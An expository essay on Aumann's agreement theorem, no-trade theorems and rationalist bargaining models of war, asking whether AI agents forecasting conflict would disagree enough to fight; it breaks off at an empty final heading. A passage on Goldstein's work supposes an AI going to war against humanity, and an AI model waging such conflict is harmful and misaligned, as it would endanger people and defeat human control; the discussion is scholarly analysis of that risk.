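# Agreement theorems and no-trade arguments applied to AI agents that forecast the outcome of conflict

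## How disagreement about who would win can lead to war

Agreement theorems give conditions under which rational people must hold the same opinion. Robert Aumann published the best known of them in 1976. It shows that two people who start from the same probabilities and then receive different information cannot hold different conclusions if those conclusions are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on). No-trade theorems apply this idea to markets and show that such traders will not bet against one another on private information alone. Political scientists have used both results to question a familiar explanation of war, that each side fights because it expects to do well. If readiness to fight is a sign of confidence, each side should learn from the other's readiness, and their estimates should move closer together. The same reasoning may apply to AI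 agents that forecast the outcome of a conflict.

War kills people and destroys property, so both sides would have done better to reach the eventual settlement without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), calls this the central puzzle about war. He thought that most existing explanations failed to address it. Even if each side gains more from a war than it loses, that does not explain why they fight, because a bargain could deliver the same gains without the losses. An explanation has to show what stops the two sides from finding that bargain.

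### The bargaining model

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. A peaceful settlement gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it otherwise. War costs them c_A and c_B, in the same units as the prize. In Fearon's version, these costs are relative to how much each side values the prize, so a state that cares little about the territory has a high cost even if it expects few losses.

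A's expected gain from war is p − c_A, and B's is 1 − p − c_B. These sum to 1 − (c_A + c_B), which is less than the prize. A therefore prefers any share above p − c_A to fighting, and B prefers any settlement that leaves A with less than p + c_B. The settlement range lies between those two limits, and its width is the total cost of the war. Fearon gives the example of two players dividing $100, either of whom can pay $20 for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

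The result requires a prize that the sides can divide and leaders who do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and Fearon considered neither condition demanding. Some disputes look indivisible, such as which prince should take a throne, but states can add side payments or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts. Each side must also be able to commit to the bargain. A side that will be much stronger in ten years cannot easily convince the other that it will still respect today's border, and Fearon counted such commitment problems among his main explanations of war. These problems can cause war even between sides that agree exactly on the odds of winning, so an agreement theorem does not rule it out.

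So far both sides have used the same p. Now let A put its own chance of winning at p_A, while B puts A's chance at p_B (and so its own at 1 − p_B). A will take no less than p_A − c_A. B will concede no more than p_B + c_B. Some division satisfies both exactly when the first number is no larger than the second, which rearranges to:

p_A − p_B ≤ c_A + c_B

When the gap between the estimates equals the combined costs, only one division remains, and it leaves both sides indifferent between settling and fighting. When the gap is larger, no division is left, because the two sides' expected gains from war add up to more than the prize. "Mutual optimism" here refers to this condition, which is stronger than disagreement. Two sides whose estimates of their own chances add up to 1.1 can still settle if the war would cost them 0.2 in total.

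Branislav Slantchev's lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (2014) define mutual optimism in the same way and split the gap between the sides' estimates into two factors. In this version, A is either strong, with a high chance of winning, or weak, with a low one, and the sides hold different beliefs about which. The gap equals the difference between their beliefs that A is strong multiplied by the difference between the two chances of winning. An untested weapon that might prove decisive makes the second factor large, so even a modest difference in belief can eliminate the settlement range. If the war is costly enough, no amount of optimism will eliminate it.

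### Blainey's claim and Fearon's question

The idea that such disagreements cause wars owes most to the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who wrote in *The Causes of War* (1973) that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." In the $100 example, if both players feel sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can give both of them that much. Fearon's historical example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, as were most European observers. The Japanese chief of staff thought his side had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to nearly 1.5, so no settlement could have satisfied both unless the war's total costs came to nearly half the value of the prize. The Tsar's government expected Japan to back down, so it made no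 real concessions over Korea or Manchuria in the negotiations of 1903.

Blainey's claim also suggests how wars end. On Slantchev's account, the stronger side tends to do better in battle, and because both sides can see this, their estimates converge until a settlement range reappears. Exchanging information before the war might have brought their estimates together without the heavy losses of fighting.

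Fearon disputed part of the claim, arguing that two states can agree exactly on who would win and still fight if one does not know how much the other minds the losses a war would bring. A state deciding how much territory to seize then faces a trade-off, because seizing more brings a larger gain if the other side gives way but also makes the other side more likely to fight. Under broad conditions, the best choice carries some risk of war. Disagreement about relative strength is therefore one of several causes of war.

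Fearon's deeper objection was that Blainey had not explained why the disagreement would last. Blainey attributed it to moods and to the ways nations avoid facing reality, which may well be true but describes irrational leaders. Fearon considered another explanation, that military analysts might reach different conclusions from the same facts because war is complicated. He classed this as bounded rationality, a limit on the ability to reason, and followed the economist John Harsanyi in holding that fully rational agents with the same information would assign the same probabilities. The remaining explanation was private information, which Japan had in 1904. Its intelligence service had a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia, and its leaders knew far better than any European how much a decade of reform had improved the Japanese army.

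Private information alone does not explain why such disagreements lead to war either. A rational leader with military secrets knows that the other side has secrets too, and that an estimate made without them is unreliable. Both sides could gain by sharing what they know, since a shared estimate would let them see again which settlements they both prefer to war. (Fearon noted that scholars of litigation first attributed costly trials to the parties' differing expectations, and later traced those expectations to what each party privately knew about its case.) We therefore also need to explain why rational leaders would fail to share what they know, or fail to allow for what they have not been told. Fearon's answer was that each side has a reason to lie about its strength.

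Slantchev's model puts no restriction on the two sides' beliefs about whether A is strong, and war follows if those beliefs are far enough apart. It is a separate question whether two rational agents could arrive at such beliefs and keep them while each watches the other prepare to fight. That question is easier to study with an example that specifies where the beliefs come from.

### The two-type example

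Suppose two sides, A and B, are each independently strong or weak with probability 1/2. Each side knows its own strength but not its opponent's. Game theorists call this private information a player's type. A wins with probability 0.8 if only A is strong, 0.2 if only B is strong, and 0.5 if they are equally matched. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent holds before it receives its private information. In the example, both sides start from the same one, a common prior, under which the four combinations of types are equally likely and A's overall chance of winning is 0.5. A posterior is the set of probabilities that an agent holds after updating the prior on its information by Bayes' rule, which here means discarding the combinations that the information rules out and rescaling the rest. If A learns that it is strong, B is still equally likely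 to be strong or weak, so A's posterior chance of winning is the average of 0.5 and 0.8, or 0.65. After subtracting the cost of war, A values war at 0.55. If A learns that it is weak, its posterior chance of winning is 0.35 and it values war at 0.25. The same figures apply to B when it learns its own type.

| Types | A's actual chance | A's estimate | B's estimate of A's chance | Sum of the two values of war | Settlement range (A's share) |
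|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.10 | none |
| Only A strong | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.55 to 0.75 |
| Only B strong | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.25 to 0.45 |
| Both weak | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

One time in four, both sides are strong. Each then puts its own chance of winning at 0.65, which is the right estimate for a strong side that knows nothing about its opponent. Their estimates of A's chance differ by 0.30, which is more than the total costs of war, 0.20, so together they want at least 1.10 of a prize of 1. If they had pooled their information, each would have put its chance of winning at 0.5 and valued war at 0.4, and they could have settled on any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6.

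The estimate of 0.65 averages A's chance of winning against a weak B, which is 0.8, and against a strong B, which is 0.5. Any evidence that B is strong lowers the estimate, and B's refusal of a reasonable offer might be such evidence. How much the refusal reveals depends on what a weak B would have done in the same position. Working that out requires an equilibrium, which is a plan for each side, covering what it does if strong and what it does if weak, such that neither side could do better by changing its plan while the other keeps to its own. In equilibrium each side also draws the right inferences from what it sees the other do. The figures in the table leave out these inferences because they show what each side would believe before seeing the other do anything.

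### The dispute about AI agents

People on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI, have long hoped that capable AI systems would avoid this trap. In a 2017 thread, one participant argued that any two sufficiently advanced agents would go to war, because each could fake whatever evidence it offered of its goals, even its source code. Another commenter replied that war wastes resources and happens only because the two agents hold different beliefs about its likely outcome, so at least one of them must be wrong and worse off for it. The commenter wrote that "sufficiently rational agents will never go to war" and would instead agree on how a war would probably end and divide the resources in that proportion.

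The commenter admitted that their bar for "sufficiently rational" was high and included the ability to make binding commitments. Even so, the argument has two gaps. First, agents can fight over a broken commitment without disagreeing about the odds, as another participant in the thread pointed out, citing Fearon. Second, each strong side in the two-type example already holds exactly the belief that its information supports. The two sides can do better only by learning from each other, and it remains to be shown that they would.

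The wider form of this optimism is the idea that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, which opened a series of posts on LessWrong in 2022, uses Allan Dafoe's term for this idea, the "Super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities or better.) The post raises the opposing possibility that AI systems could be capable enough to wage a costly conflict but not to avoid one.

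The philosopher Simon Goldstein comes closer to a direct rebuttal in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, where he argues that disagreement about the chance of victory is especially likely when one party is an AI. Tests of AI ability are often flawed, and even a sound test produces a score, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, that nobody knows how to convert into a probability of winning a war. The fighting might take place largely over data and networks, where there is little record of past conflicts. Developers also have little insight into how their systems reach their goals, and the systems can behave unexpectedly in circumstances unlike their training.

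All this makes the outcome hard to predict, but it does not necessarily make the parties disagree about it. Goldstein acknowledges that the two sides might be uncertain in the same way and arrive at the same odds. In the two-type example, if neither side knew even its own type, both would estimate the probability at 0.5 and could settle easily. He therefore gives further reasons to expect disagreement. Humans and AIs may analyze the same data by quite different methods. Human leaders may be overconfident because they have never seriously considered that an AI could be an opponent to bargain with. Bluffing may also work better than usual when neither side has a firm estimate to check the bluff against.

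Goldstein is writing about a war between AI and humanity, and his reasons apply unevenly to a dispute between two AI agents. Measurement would still be difficult, perhaps doubly so. Human overconfidence would no longer be a factor, unless the agents had picked it up from human writing or from the people they work for. The difference in method is the hardest reason to judge. Two copies of one model would presumably interpret the same evidence the same way, but systems from rival developers might not. By Harsanyi's standard, which Fearon adopted, if the agents still differed after sharing all their information, at least one of them would be less than fully rational. The commenter's prediction is about agents that meet that standard, while Goldstein's is about systems that people might actually build.

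## What Aumann's agreement theorem says and assumes

The two strong sides in the two-type example disagree only because each has information that the other lacks. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) gives conditions under which their disagreement could not survive once each side learned the other's estimate. Aumann wrote that he published the result "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is trivial once the right framework is in place. Most of the difficulty lies in that framework, especially in the definition of common knowledge.

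### States, partitions and common knowledge

A state is a full description of everything relevant, including what each agent learns, and exactly one state is true. The two-type example has four states: both sides strong, only A strong, only B strong, and both weak. An agent's information sorts the states into groups called cells, which form the agent's information partition. The agent can tell which cell contains the true state but cannot distinguish between the states in that cell. A knows only its own strength, so one of its cells contains "both strong" and "only A strong", and the other contains the remaining two states. One of B's cells contains "both strong" and "only B strong".

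An event is a set of states, such as the two in which A is strong. An agent knows an event if it holds in every state of the agent's current cell. To check whether A knows that B knows it, we collect the cell B would have in each state that A considers possible and see whether the event holds throughout those cells. Each further level ("A knows that B knows that A knows") adds any cells that overlap with the ones already collected. Eventually the collection stops growing, and an event that holds in every state in it is common knowledge.

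Repeating this from every starting state divides the states into blocks, the smallest groups that split no cell of either agent. This set of blocks is the finest common coarsening of the two partitions. In the two-type example, suppose that both sides are strong. A cannot rule out the state in which only A is strong. In that state B would be weak and could not rule out that A is weak too, and if both were weak, A could not rule out that only B is strong. All four states therefore belong to one block. A's estimate of 0.65 is not common knowledge, because the block includes states in which A would estimate 0.35.

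### The theorem and its proof

Aumann's theorem is about two people with a common prior. If their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal, no matter how different the two people's information is.

To prove it, suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior for an event E is q and Bob's is r. Let P be the block that contains the true state. Ann's posterior must be q in every state of P, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge. P is made up of whole cells of Ann's partition, and in each of those cells E accounts for a fraction q of the probability. Adding up the cells gives

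Prob(E and P) = q × Prob(P)

P is also made up of whole cells of Bob's partition, with a posterior of r in each, so Prob(E and P) also equals r × Prob(P). Both q and r are therefore the probability of E given P, which means that they are the same number. The last step needs the common prior, because Ann and Bob must agree on how much of P's probability belongs to E. (Ziv Hellman later showed that if the priors differ only slightly, in a suitable sense, so do commonly known posteriors.)

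The same reasoning works for the average of any quantity, and *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) presents it in that form. In the two-type example, the quantity is A's chance of winning, which averages 0.5 over the single block. If both sides' estimates were common knowledge, both would have to be 0.5. The actual estimates of 0.65 and 0.35 are consistent with the theorem because neither is common knowledge.

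The theorem also holds for ranges rather than exact numbers. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, prove that if it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior lies in one range and Bob's in another, the two ranges must overlap, because the probability of E given P lies in both. So it cannot be common knowledge that A puts its own chance of winning above 0.6 while B puts A's chance below 0.4. This version suits conflict better than the original because a side's actions seldom reveal its exact estimate.

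### Why knowing the other's estimate is not enough

Aumann showed with a small example that the result fails if each person merely knows the other's posterior. There are four equally likely states, w, x, y and z. Ann's cells are {w, x} and {y, z}, and Bob's are {w, x, y} and {z}. The event is {w, z}, and the true state is w. Ann's posterior is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, so they disagree. Yet Ann knows Bob's posterior because it is the same in w and x, and Bob knows Ann's because hers is 1/2 in every state.

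Knowledge fails one level higher, because Bob does not know that Ann knows his posterior. He cannot rule out y, and in y Ann could not rule out z, where Bob would be certain of the event.

Adding more levels does not solve the problem unless they go on forever. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, considered finite models in which agents may have different priors but treat the same states as possible. He showed that for any such model and any finite number of levels, there is another model in which the agents share a common prior and have the same knowledge and the same beliefs about beliefs up to that level. Two agents with a common prior can therefore know that they disagree, know that they know it, and so on through a thousand levels.

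### How a dialogue reaches agreement

A public statement can create all the levels of knowledge at once. Aumann remarked that if two people tell each other their posteriors and trust each other, the posteriors become common knowledge. But each person may revise after hearing the other's posterior, and they then have to announce the revised posteriors too. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that if the partitions are finite, this exchange must eventually end in agreement.

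A standard example has nine equally likely states. Ann's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, and Bob's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. Both estimate the probability of the event {3, 4}, and the true state is 1.

| Announcement | States it publicly rules out | States left |
|---|---|---|
| Ann says 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob says 1/2 | 5, 6 | 1 to 4 |
| Ann says 1/3 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
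| Bob says 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

Ann would have said 0 in states 7 to 9, so her first announcement rules them out. Bob would have said 0 in states 5 and 6, so his announcement rules those out. Each listener could have predicted the other's announcement, but both announcements change what is common knowledge. If the true state were 4, Ann would now know it, because Bob's answer would have eliminated the other two states in her cell, and she would say 1. When she repeats 1/3, Bob learns that the state is not 4 and adopts her figure. Ann's estimate stays the same throughout.

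Aaronson explains why such a dialogue cannot go on forever. As long as the two opinions differ, an announcement must split at least one cell, and Bayesian agents who forget nothing never rejoin the pieces. A finite set of states allows only finitely many splits. When the splitting stops, the posteriors are common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal. (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also constructed dialogues in which both people repeat the same conflicting figures for any chosen number of rounds before they agree.)

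In the two-type example, the sides agree after one exchange of estimates. If both are strong, A says its chance of winning is 0.65, and B says A's chance is 0.35. Only a strong B would say 0.35, so A learns that B is strong, and B likewise learns that A is strong. Both now put A's chance at 0.5, which reopens the settlement range.

Honest exchange can change both sides' estimates even when they start out equal. If only A is strong, both sides first put A's chance of winning at 0.65, by coincidence and without knowing that they agree. A then learns that B is weak, B learns that A is strong, and both move to 0.8.

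If A is strong, it cannot predict whether the exchange will raise or lower its estimate. The estimate is equally likely to fall to 0.5 or rise to 0.8, and the average of those is its current estimate of 0.65. Aaronson points out that this holds for Bayesian agents in general. An agent that expected the next message to lower its estimate should have lowered it already.

One exchange was enough because each figure could come from only one type. Aumann's illustration shows what happens otherwise. Two people want the probability that a coin will land heads on its next toss, and start out considering every possible bias equally likely. Each sees one toss, one heads and the other tails, so their posteriors are 2/3 and 1/3. Once they exchange these figures, both revise to 1/2. Suppose instead that each has seen four tosses, three heads and a tail for one and the reverse for the other. The posteriors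 are again 2/3 and 1/3, but neither person knows how many tosses the other has seen. Each may reasonably give more weight to their own evidence, so their figures may still differ after the first revision. They would then have to keep exchanging figures, drawing on a shared prior about how many tosses each was likely to get.

Two people can also agree on a posterior different from the one they would have reached by pooling their information. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found such cases but showed that they are rare in a precise mathematical sense.

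### What the proof takes for granted

Aumann knew that his theorem seemed to conflict with experience, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. He did not think this proved that they have different priors, because people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic errors in calculating their posteriors.

*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (Lederman 2015) identifies four premises that the theorem's proof uses but its usual statement leaves out. All four concern what the agents commonly know about each other. For each premise, Lederman constructs an example in which it fails and the agents hold different posteriors that are common knowledge, even though in the true state both share a prior, update it correctly and have no false information.

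One premise is that the agents commonly know which prior they share. Suppose Ann and Bob each judge the probability that a die roll is even. Ann learns whether the roll was 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6, and her prior gives the six faces equal probability. Bob learns whether the roll was low (1–3) or high (4–6). He has the same prior as Ann if it was low, but if it was high, his prior makes 5 four times as likely as any other face. Ann's posterior is always 1/2 and Bob's is always 1/3, so both posteriors are common knowledge. If the roll was low, they share a prior but still disagree. In another of Lederman's examples, the agents commonly know that they share a prior but not which one, and the theorem's conclusion still fails.

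The agents must also commonly know that they both update by Bayes' rule. Suppose they roll the die again and both accept that all six numbers are equally likely. Ann learns whether the roll was 1–3 or 4–6, and Bob learns whether it was 1–2 or 3–6. The event is "a 1 or a 6". Ann's posterior is 1/3 in either case. Bob's is 1/2 if he learns 1–2. If he learns 3–6, it should be 1/4, but he breaks Bayes' rule and says 1/2. If the roll was a 1, Bob made no mistake, but Ann learns nothing from his answer because he gives the same one whatever he learns, so she stays at 1/3. If she knew that he always followed Bayes' rule, his answer would tell her that the roll was 1–2, and she would move to 1/2.

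The theorem also requires, less obviously, that an agent who knows something knows that it knows it, and that this too is common knowledge. In Lederman's example, a person judges the size of a distant rectangle by eye and cannot detect differences smaller than 0.6 centimeters. A simplified version has six possible rectangles, four of which belong to the event in question. If the viewer sees the 10 by 10 rectangle, she can rule out all but that one and the 10.5 by 10.5 one. If she were looking at the 10.5 by 10.5 one, she could not rule out a third, which measures 11 by 10.5. So when she sees the first, she knows that she is not looking at the third, but she does not know that she knows it. Her posterior for the event is 1/2 whichever rectangle she sees. Someone who knows the setup but has not looked gives the event a probability of 2/3, and neither can learn anything from the other's answer.

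The theorem still holds if agents sometimes fail to notice what they do not know, as when someone draws no conclusion from a dog's failure to bark. Geanakoplos (1989) worked out exactly which information-processing errors are compatible with it.

Lederman's last premise is that the agents commonly know that they update only on truths. Suppose Ann is certain of a claim and would be certain of it even if it were false. Bob knows this about her and is undecided about the claim. Even if Ann is right, they can know each other's posteriors and still disagree, because Bob has no reason to treat her certainty as evidence.

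The examples about priors and updating rely on a coincidence. If Bob's faulty answer after learning 3–6 had been 0.4, Ann would have inferred from his saying 1/2 that the roll was 1–2, and they would have agreed. Lederman concedes that these examples feel artificial but believes more natural ones are possible when people are uncertain over a continuous range of probabilities. The example about truth works without a coincidence, with any prior that gives both possibilities some weight, and people often suspect each other of being mistaken.

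A small change to the two-type example shows how this could lead to war. Suppose each side has to measure its own strength, and measurements are right only 60% of the time. Each side treats its own measurement as fact but allows for errors in the other's. Both sides are strong, measure correctly, and report honestly. A gives B a 0.6 chance of being strong, so it puts its own chance of winning at 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.62. B reasons the same way and puts A's chance at 0.38. The gap is 0.24, more than the 0.20 that war would cost, so there is no settlement range. Further talk would not help, because each side can already predict what the other will say. If each had doubted its own measurement as much as its opponent's, both would have put A's chance at 0.5. An AI agent that fully trusted its own capability tests but only partly trusted its rival's would be in the same position.

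### When knowledge is only nearly common

Real agents are rarely certain of anything at every level, so it matters whether the result survives a small shortfall in certainty. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replaced knowledge with belief of at least some probability p. The posteriors are "common p-belief" if an event has occurred such that, whenever it occurs, everyone assigns a probability of at least p both to that event and to the posteriors being what they are. They proved that such posteriors can differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, lowered the limit to 1 − p and showed that this is the lowest possible limit. In his example with p = 0.9, one agent is certain of an event and the other gives it a probability of 0.9.

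If war would cost 0.20 in total, Neeman's limit means that a settlement range remains whenever the two estimates are common 0.8-belief. In the original two-type example, the estimates of two strong sides are only common 1/2-belief before the exchange, because each side thinks its opponent is as likely to be weak as strong. The limit is then 0.5, and the actual gap of 0.30 is within it.

"Nearly common knowledge" needs a careful definition. Stephen Morris proved that common p-belief is a much stronger condition than each agent being almost sure of the other's estimate, almost sure that the other is almost sure, and so on without end. For any level of confidence short of certainty, he found events that almost always satisfy the weaker condition but never reach common r-belief for a given r above one half.

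Pawlowitsch and colleagues measure the shortfall in a way that suits noisy communication. Suppose that each agent can work out the other's posterior only approximately, with an average squared error of ε. They show that the average squared gap between the posteriors is then at most 2√(εV), where V is the variance of the quantity the agents are estimating. For a war that either side is equally likely to win, V is 0.25, so the average squared gap is at most √ε. If each side typically misjudges the other's estimate by 0.01, the typical gap between the estimates is at most 0.1. An error of 0.05 raises the maximum typical gap to about 0.22, slightly more than the cost of war in the two-type example.

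## From no-trade theorems to the claim that rational agents cannot agree to fight

Rivals rarely tell each other their estimates, but each can see whether the other is willing to fight. Traders get similar evidence when they see whether anyone will take the other side of a deal. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) begins with a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season. It proves that under certain conditions the trader cannot profit from this apparent advantage in the futures market, because no deal based on private information alone will suit both sides.

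### Why an accepted bet is bad news

The theorem assumes that traders have already made every exchange that could help one of them without hurting another. Anyone who wanted insurance against a bad harvest, for example, has already bought it. Each trader then receives private information, so their posteriors will usually differ. Suppose it is common knowledge that a new trade is feasible and that every trader is willing to accept it. If none of them likes risk for its own sake, they must all be indifferent between trading and not trading. If they all strictly dislike risk, no trade takes place.

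To see why, suppose that at least one trader would gain. Before anyone received any information, the traders could have agreed to make this trade whenever the commonly known event occurred, and to do nothing otherwise. On average, that agreement would have helped at least one of them and hurt nobody. But they had already made every exchange of that kind, so no such trade can exist.

Milgrom and Stokey require "concordant" beliefs rather than a common prior. Traders may start with different odds on the harvest, but they must agree on how likely each report would be if the harvest were good and if it were poor. The result holds despite the different starting odds because the traders have already bet on them in the earlier round.

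After that round, a trader's only reason to make a new deal is the hope of a favorable bet, and the other side's willingness to accept is evidence that the bet is bad. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

Milgrom and Stokey work through a bet that shows how much reasoning this can take. In the version below, which adds names and a harvest, Bob pays Ann a dollar if the harvest is good, and she pays him a dollar if it is poor.

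| State | Probability of this state and a good harvest | Probability of this state and a poor harvest | States Ann considers possible | States Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3, 4 | 4, 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4, 5 |

The true state is 3. Ann gives a good harvest a probability of 2/3, and Bob gives a poor one the same probability, so both accept the bet if they consider only their own information. Ann might be more careful and ask what Bob would do in each state she considers possible. He would accept in state 3, and also in state 4, where he would put the chance of a poor harvest at 5/9. Ann therefore seems to learn nothing from his acceptance, and she still takes the bet.

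To see the flaw in her reasoning, Ann has to consider state 1, even though both of them know it is false. Bob would refuse in state 1 because he would know that a good harvest was likely. So if Ann knew only that the state was 1 or 2, she could infer from his acceptance that it was 2, where a poor harvest is three times as likely as a good one, and she should refuse. By the same argument, Bob should refuse if he knows only that the state is 4 or 5. Ann can therefore infer that Bob accepts only when he knows that the state is 2 or 3. She has already ruled out state 2, so if he accepts, the state must be 3, where the two harvests are equally likely. The bet then has an expected value of zero for her and, by the same reasoning, for Bob, so both refuse if they dislike risk even slightly.

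Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982), in *Don't Bet on It*, reached a similar conclusion by modeling the conversation that might precede a bet. If two people share a prior and their information partitions are common knowledge, discussing whether to accept the bet reveals enough to make it unacceptable. In the harvest example, Ann could begin by saying she would accept, which rules out state 5. Bob would now refuse in state 4 as well as state 1, so if he says he would accept, only states 2 and 3 remain. Ann then knows that the state is 3 and has no reason to bet.

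Traders can learn from one another even if they never trade. Milgrom and Stokey showed that when the market reopens, there is always an equilibrium in which the change in relative prices reveals everything relevant in the traders' combined information. A military dispute has no such price, so two sides may decline to fight without either learning what the other knew.

### How a war resembles a bet

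Suppose that A and B can either fight or accept a settlement that gives A a share s of the prize. Both believe that A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost them c_A and c_B. Compared with settling, A expects to gain p − s − c_A from war, and B expects to gain s − p − c_B. Without the costs, one side's gain would be the other's loss, as in a bet. With them, the two gains add up to −(c_A + c_B), so at least one side expects to do worse by fighting. This makes war harder to agree on than a bet, which risk-neutral players might accept if they expected to break even.

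War also differs from a bet because a country that does not want to fight may be invaded, whereas someone who turns down a bet keeps what they have. Even if both countries avoid war, they may not know in advance what settlement they will reach.

The political scientists Fey and Ramsay applied the no-trade argument to war in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) and introduced it with a dice game. Two players each roll a die and look only at their own. They then announce simultaneously whether they want to play. If both do, the higher roll wins 1, the lower loses 1, and a tie is worth nothing, but each player also pays a cost of less than 1/6. If either declines, both get zero.

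Players who considered only their own roll would play with a 4, 5 or 6. Against an opponent who does the same, a 4 cannot win, and a 5 is equally likely to win, tie or lose, which does not cover the cost of playing. Both players would therefore play only with a 6, but then they would always tie and still pay the cost. So neither player should agree to play, whatever they roll. In a military dispute, a high roll corresponds to a good report about one's own troops or allies.

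### Fey and Ramsay's theorem

The general result applies to two countries with a common prior, each of which divides the possible states of the world into cells, as Aumann's agents do. War does some damage to both in every state. It happens only if both stand firm. If either chooses to negotiate, they reach a settlement that divides the whole prize. Its terms may depend on the state, including facts that only one country knows, but not on which country chose to negotiate.

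War must also be self-evident, meaning that in every state in which the countries fight, both know that they are about to. This makes the coming war common knowledge. Fey and Ramsay proved that under these conditions there is no equilibrium in which war occurs. (They define mutual optimism as each side thinking that its chance of winning is greater than the share it expects from a settlement. This leaves out the costs of war, although their proof includes them.)

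For the proof, suppose that there is such an equilibrium, and let W be the set of states in which the countries fight. Because war is self-evident, W is made up of whole cells of A's partition, like the block in Aumann's proof. In each of those cells A must expect at least as much from war as from the settlement, since otherwise it would have negotiated. Let p_W be A's chance of winning given W. Averaging over A's cells gives

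p_W − c_A ≥ s

W is also made up of whole cells of B's partition, so the same step for B gives

(1 − p_W) − c_B ≥ 1 − s

Adding the two inequalities and subtracting 1 from each side leaves

−(c_A + c_B) ≥ 0

The two inequalities cannot both hold because war is costly, so the countries never fight. The common prior ensures that the same p_W appears in both inequalities. The settlement share s cancels out, so the argument works for any division of the prize, including one that varies from state to state.

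For this result to hold, each country needs to know only that both are about to fight. Their estimates don't have to be common knowledge, as they do in Aumann's theorem.

### The two-type example under mutual consent

Suppose the two sides in the two-type example fight only if both choose war, and otherwise split the prize equally. A weak side would get 0.4 from fighting another weak side and 0.1 from fighting a strong one. Both are less than 0.5, so it never chooses war.

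If strong sides acted on their initial value of war, 0.55, they would fight whenever they met, and each would get 0.4 instead of the 0.5 it could have had. The table shows what a strong A would get from each choice if a strong B were prepared to fight.

| B's type | B's choice | A's payoff if it chooses war | A's payoff if it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Settle | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Strong | War | 0.4 | 0.5 |

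A weak side will never agree to fight a strong one, so A's choice affects the outcome only if B is strong, and in that case A does better by settling. Judging a choice only by the cases where it makes a difference is called contingent reasoning. The value of 0.55 is an average that includes the 0.7 a strong side would get from fighting a weak one, which never happens. A strong B can reason the same way, so war never occurs.

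Two strong sides can remain mutually optimistic, each still putting its own chance of winning at 0.65, but neither acts on it.

In this version the two sides choose at the same time, so a strong A does not know whether there will be a war, and war is therefore not self-evident. The proof still works with a small change. In equilibrium, a side that chooses war must prefer it on average over the states in which the other side also fights, because its choice matters only in those states. These states make up W, so the same two inequalities follow.

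If war required both sides' consent, even a very unequal settlement would survive. Suppose A received 0.9 of the prize without a fight and B received 0.1. If B were strong, it would much rather fight, since war would give it 0.4 or 0.7. But A could get at most 0.7 from war, so it would always refuse. Peace would depend entirely on A's power to refuse, and Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar later objected to giving either side this power.

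### What the assumptions leave out

Fey and Ramsay do not claim that every crisis meets their conditions. They wanted to know whether mutual optimism could cause war by itself, so they needed a setting where war would not happen without it. If a side that preferred to settle could be forced to fight, the war would have a cause other than mutual optimism. This is a reasonable way to test the logic of Blainey's explanation, but it means we cannot use the theorem to estimate how often real disputes end in war.

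They also describe the result in terms of a hot line. If it is common knowledge that two countries are about to fight, and they can still talk, at least one of them will want to call with a proposal that the other will accept. Suppose instead that country A makes a large demand of country B and cannot revise it. A weak B accepts, but a strong B refuses and war begins. A learns from the refusal that B is strong and would now prefer to settle, but it cannot make another offer, so war happens even though only one side wants it.

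In another of their examples, the settlement depends on who stands firm. Both sides know that each has an even chance of winning a prize worth 1, and that war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. If both stand firm, they fight and get 0.4 each on average. If both negotiate, they get 0.5 each. If only one stands firm, it gets the whole prize and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by standing firm whatever the other does, so they fight even though they agree on the odds.

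Fey and Ramsay suggest that historians reconsider some wars, including the First World War, which writers often attribute to optimism on both sides. But the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, wrote that a conflict with Russia was likely within a year or two and that Germany had to fight while it could still come out fairly well. A war begun for that reason would result from a commitment problem, and Germany could have started it without expecting to do particularly well.

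### Agents that make mistakes

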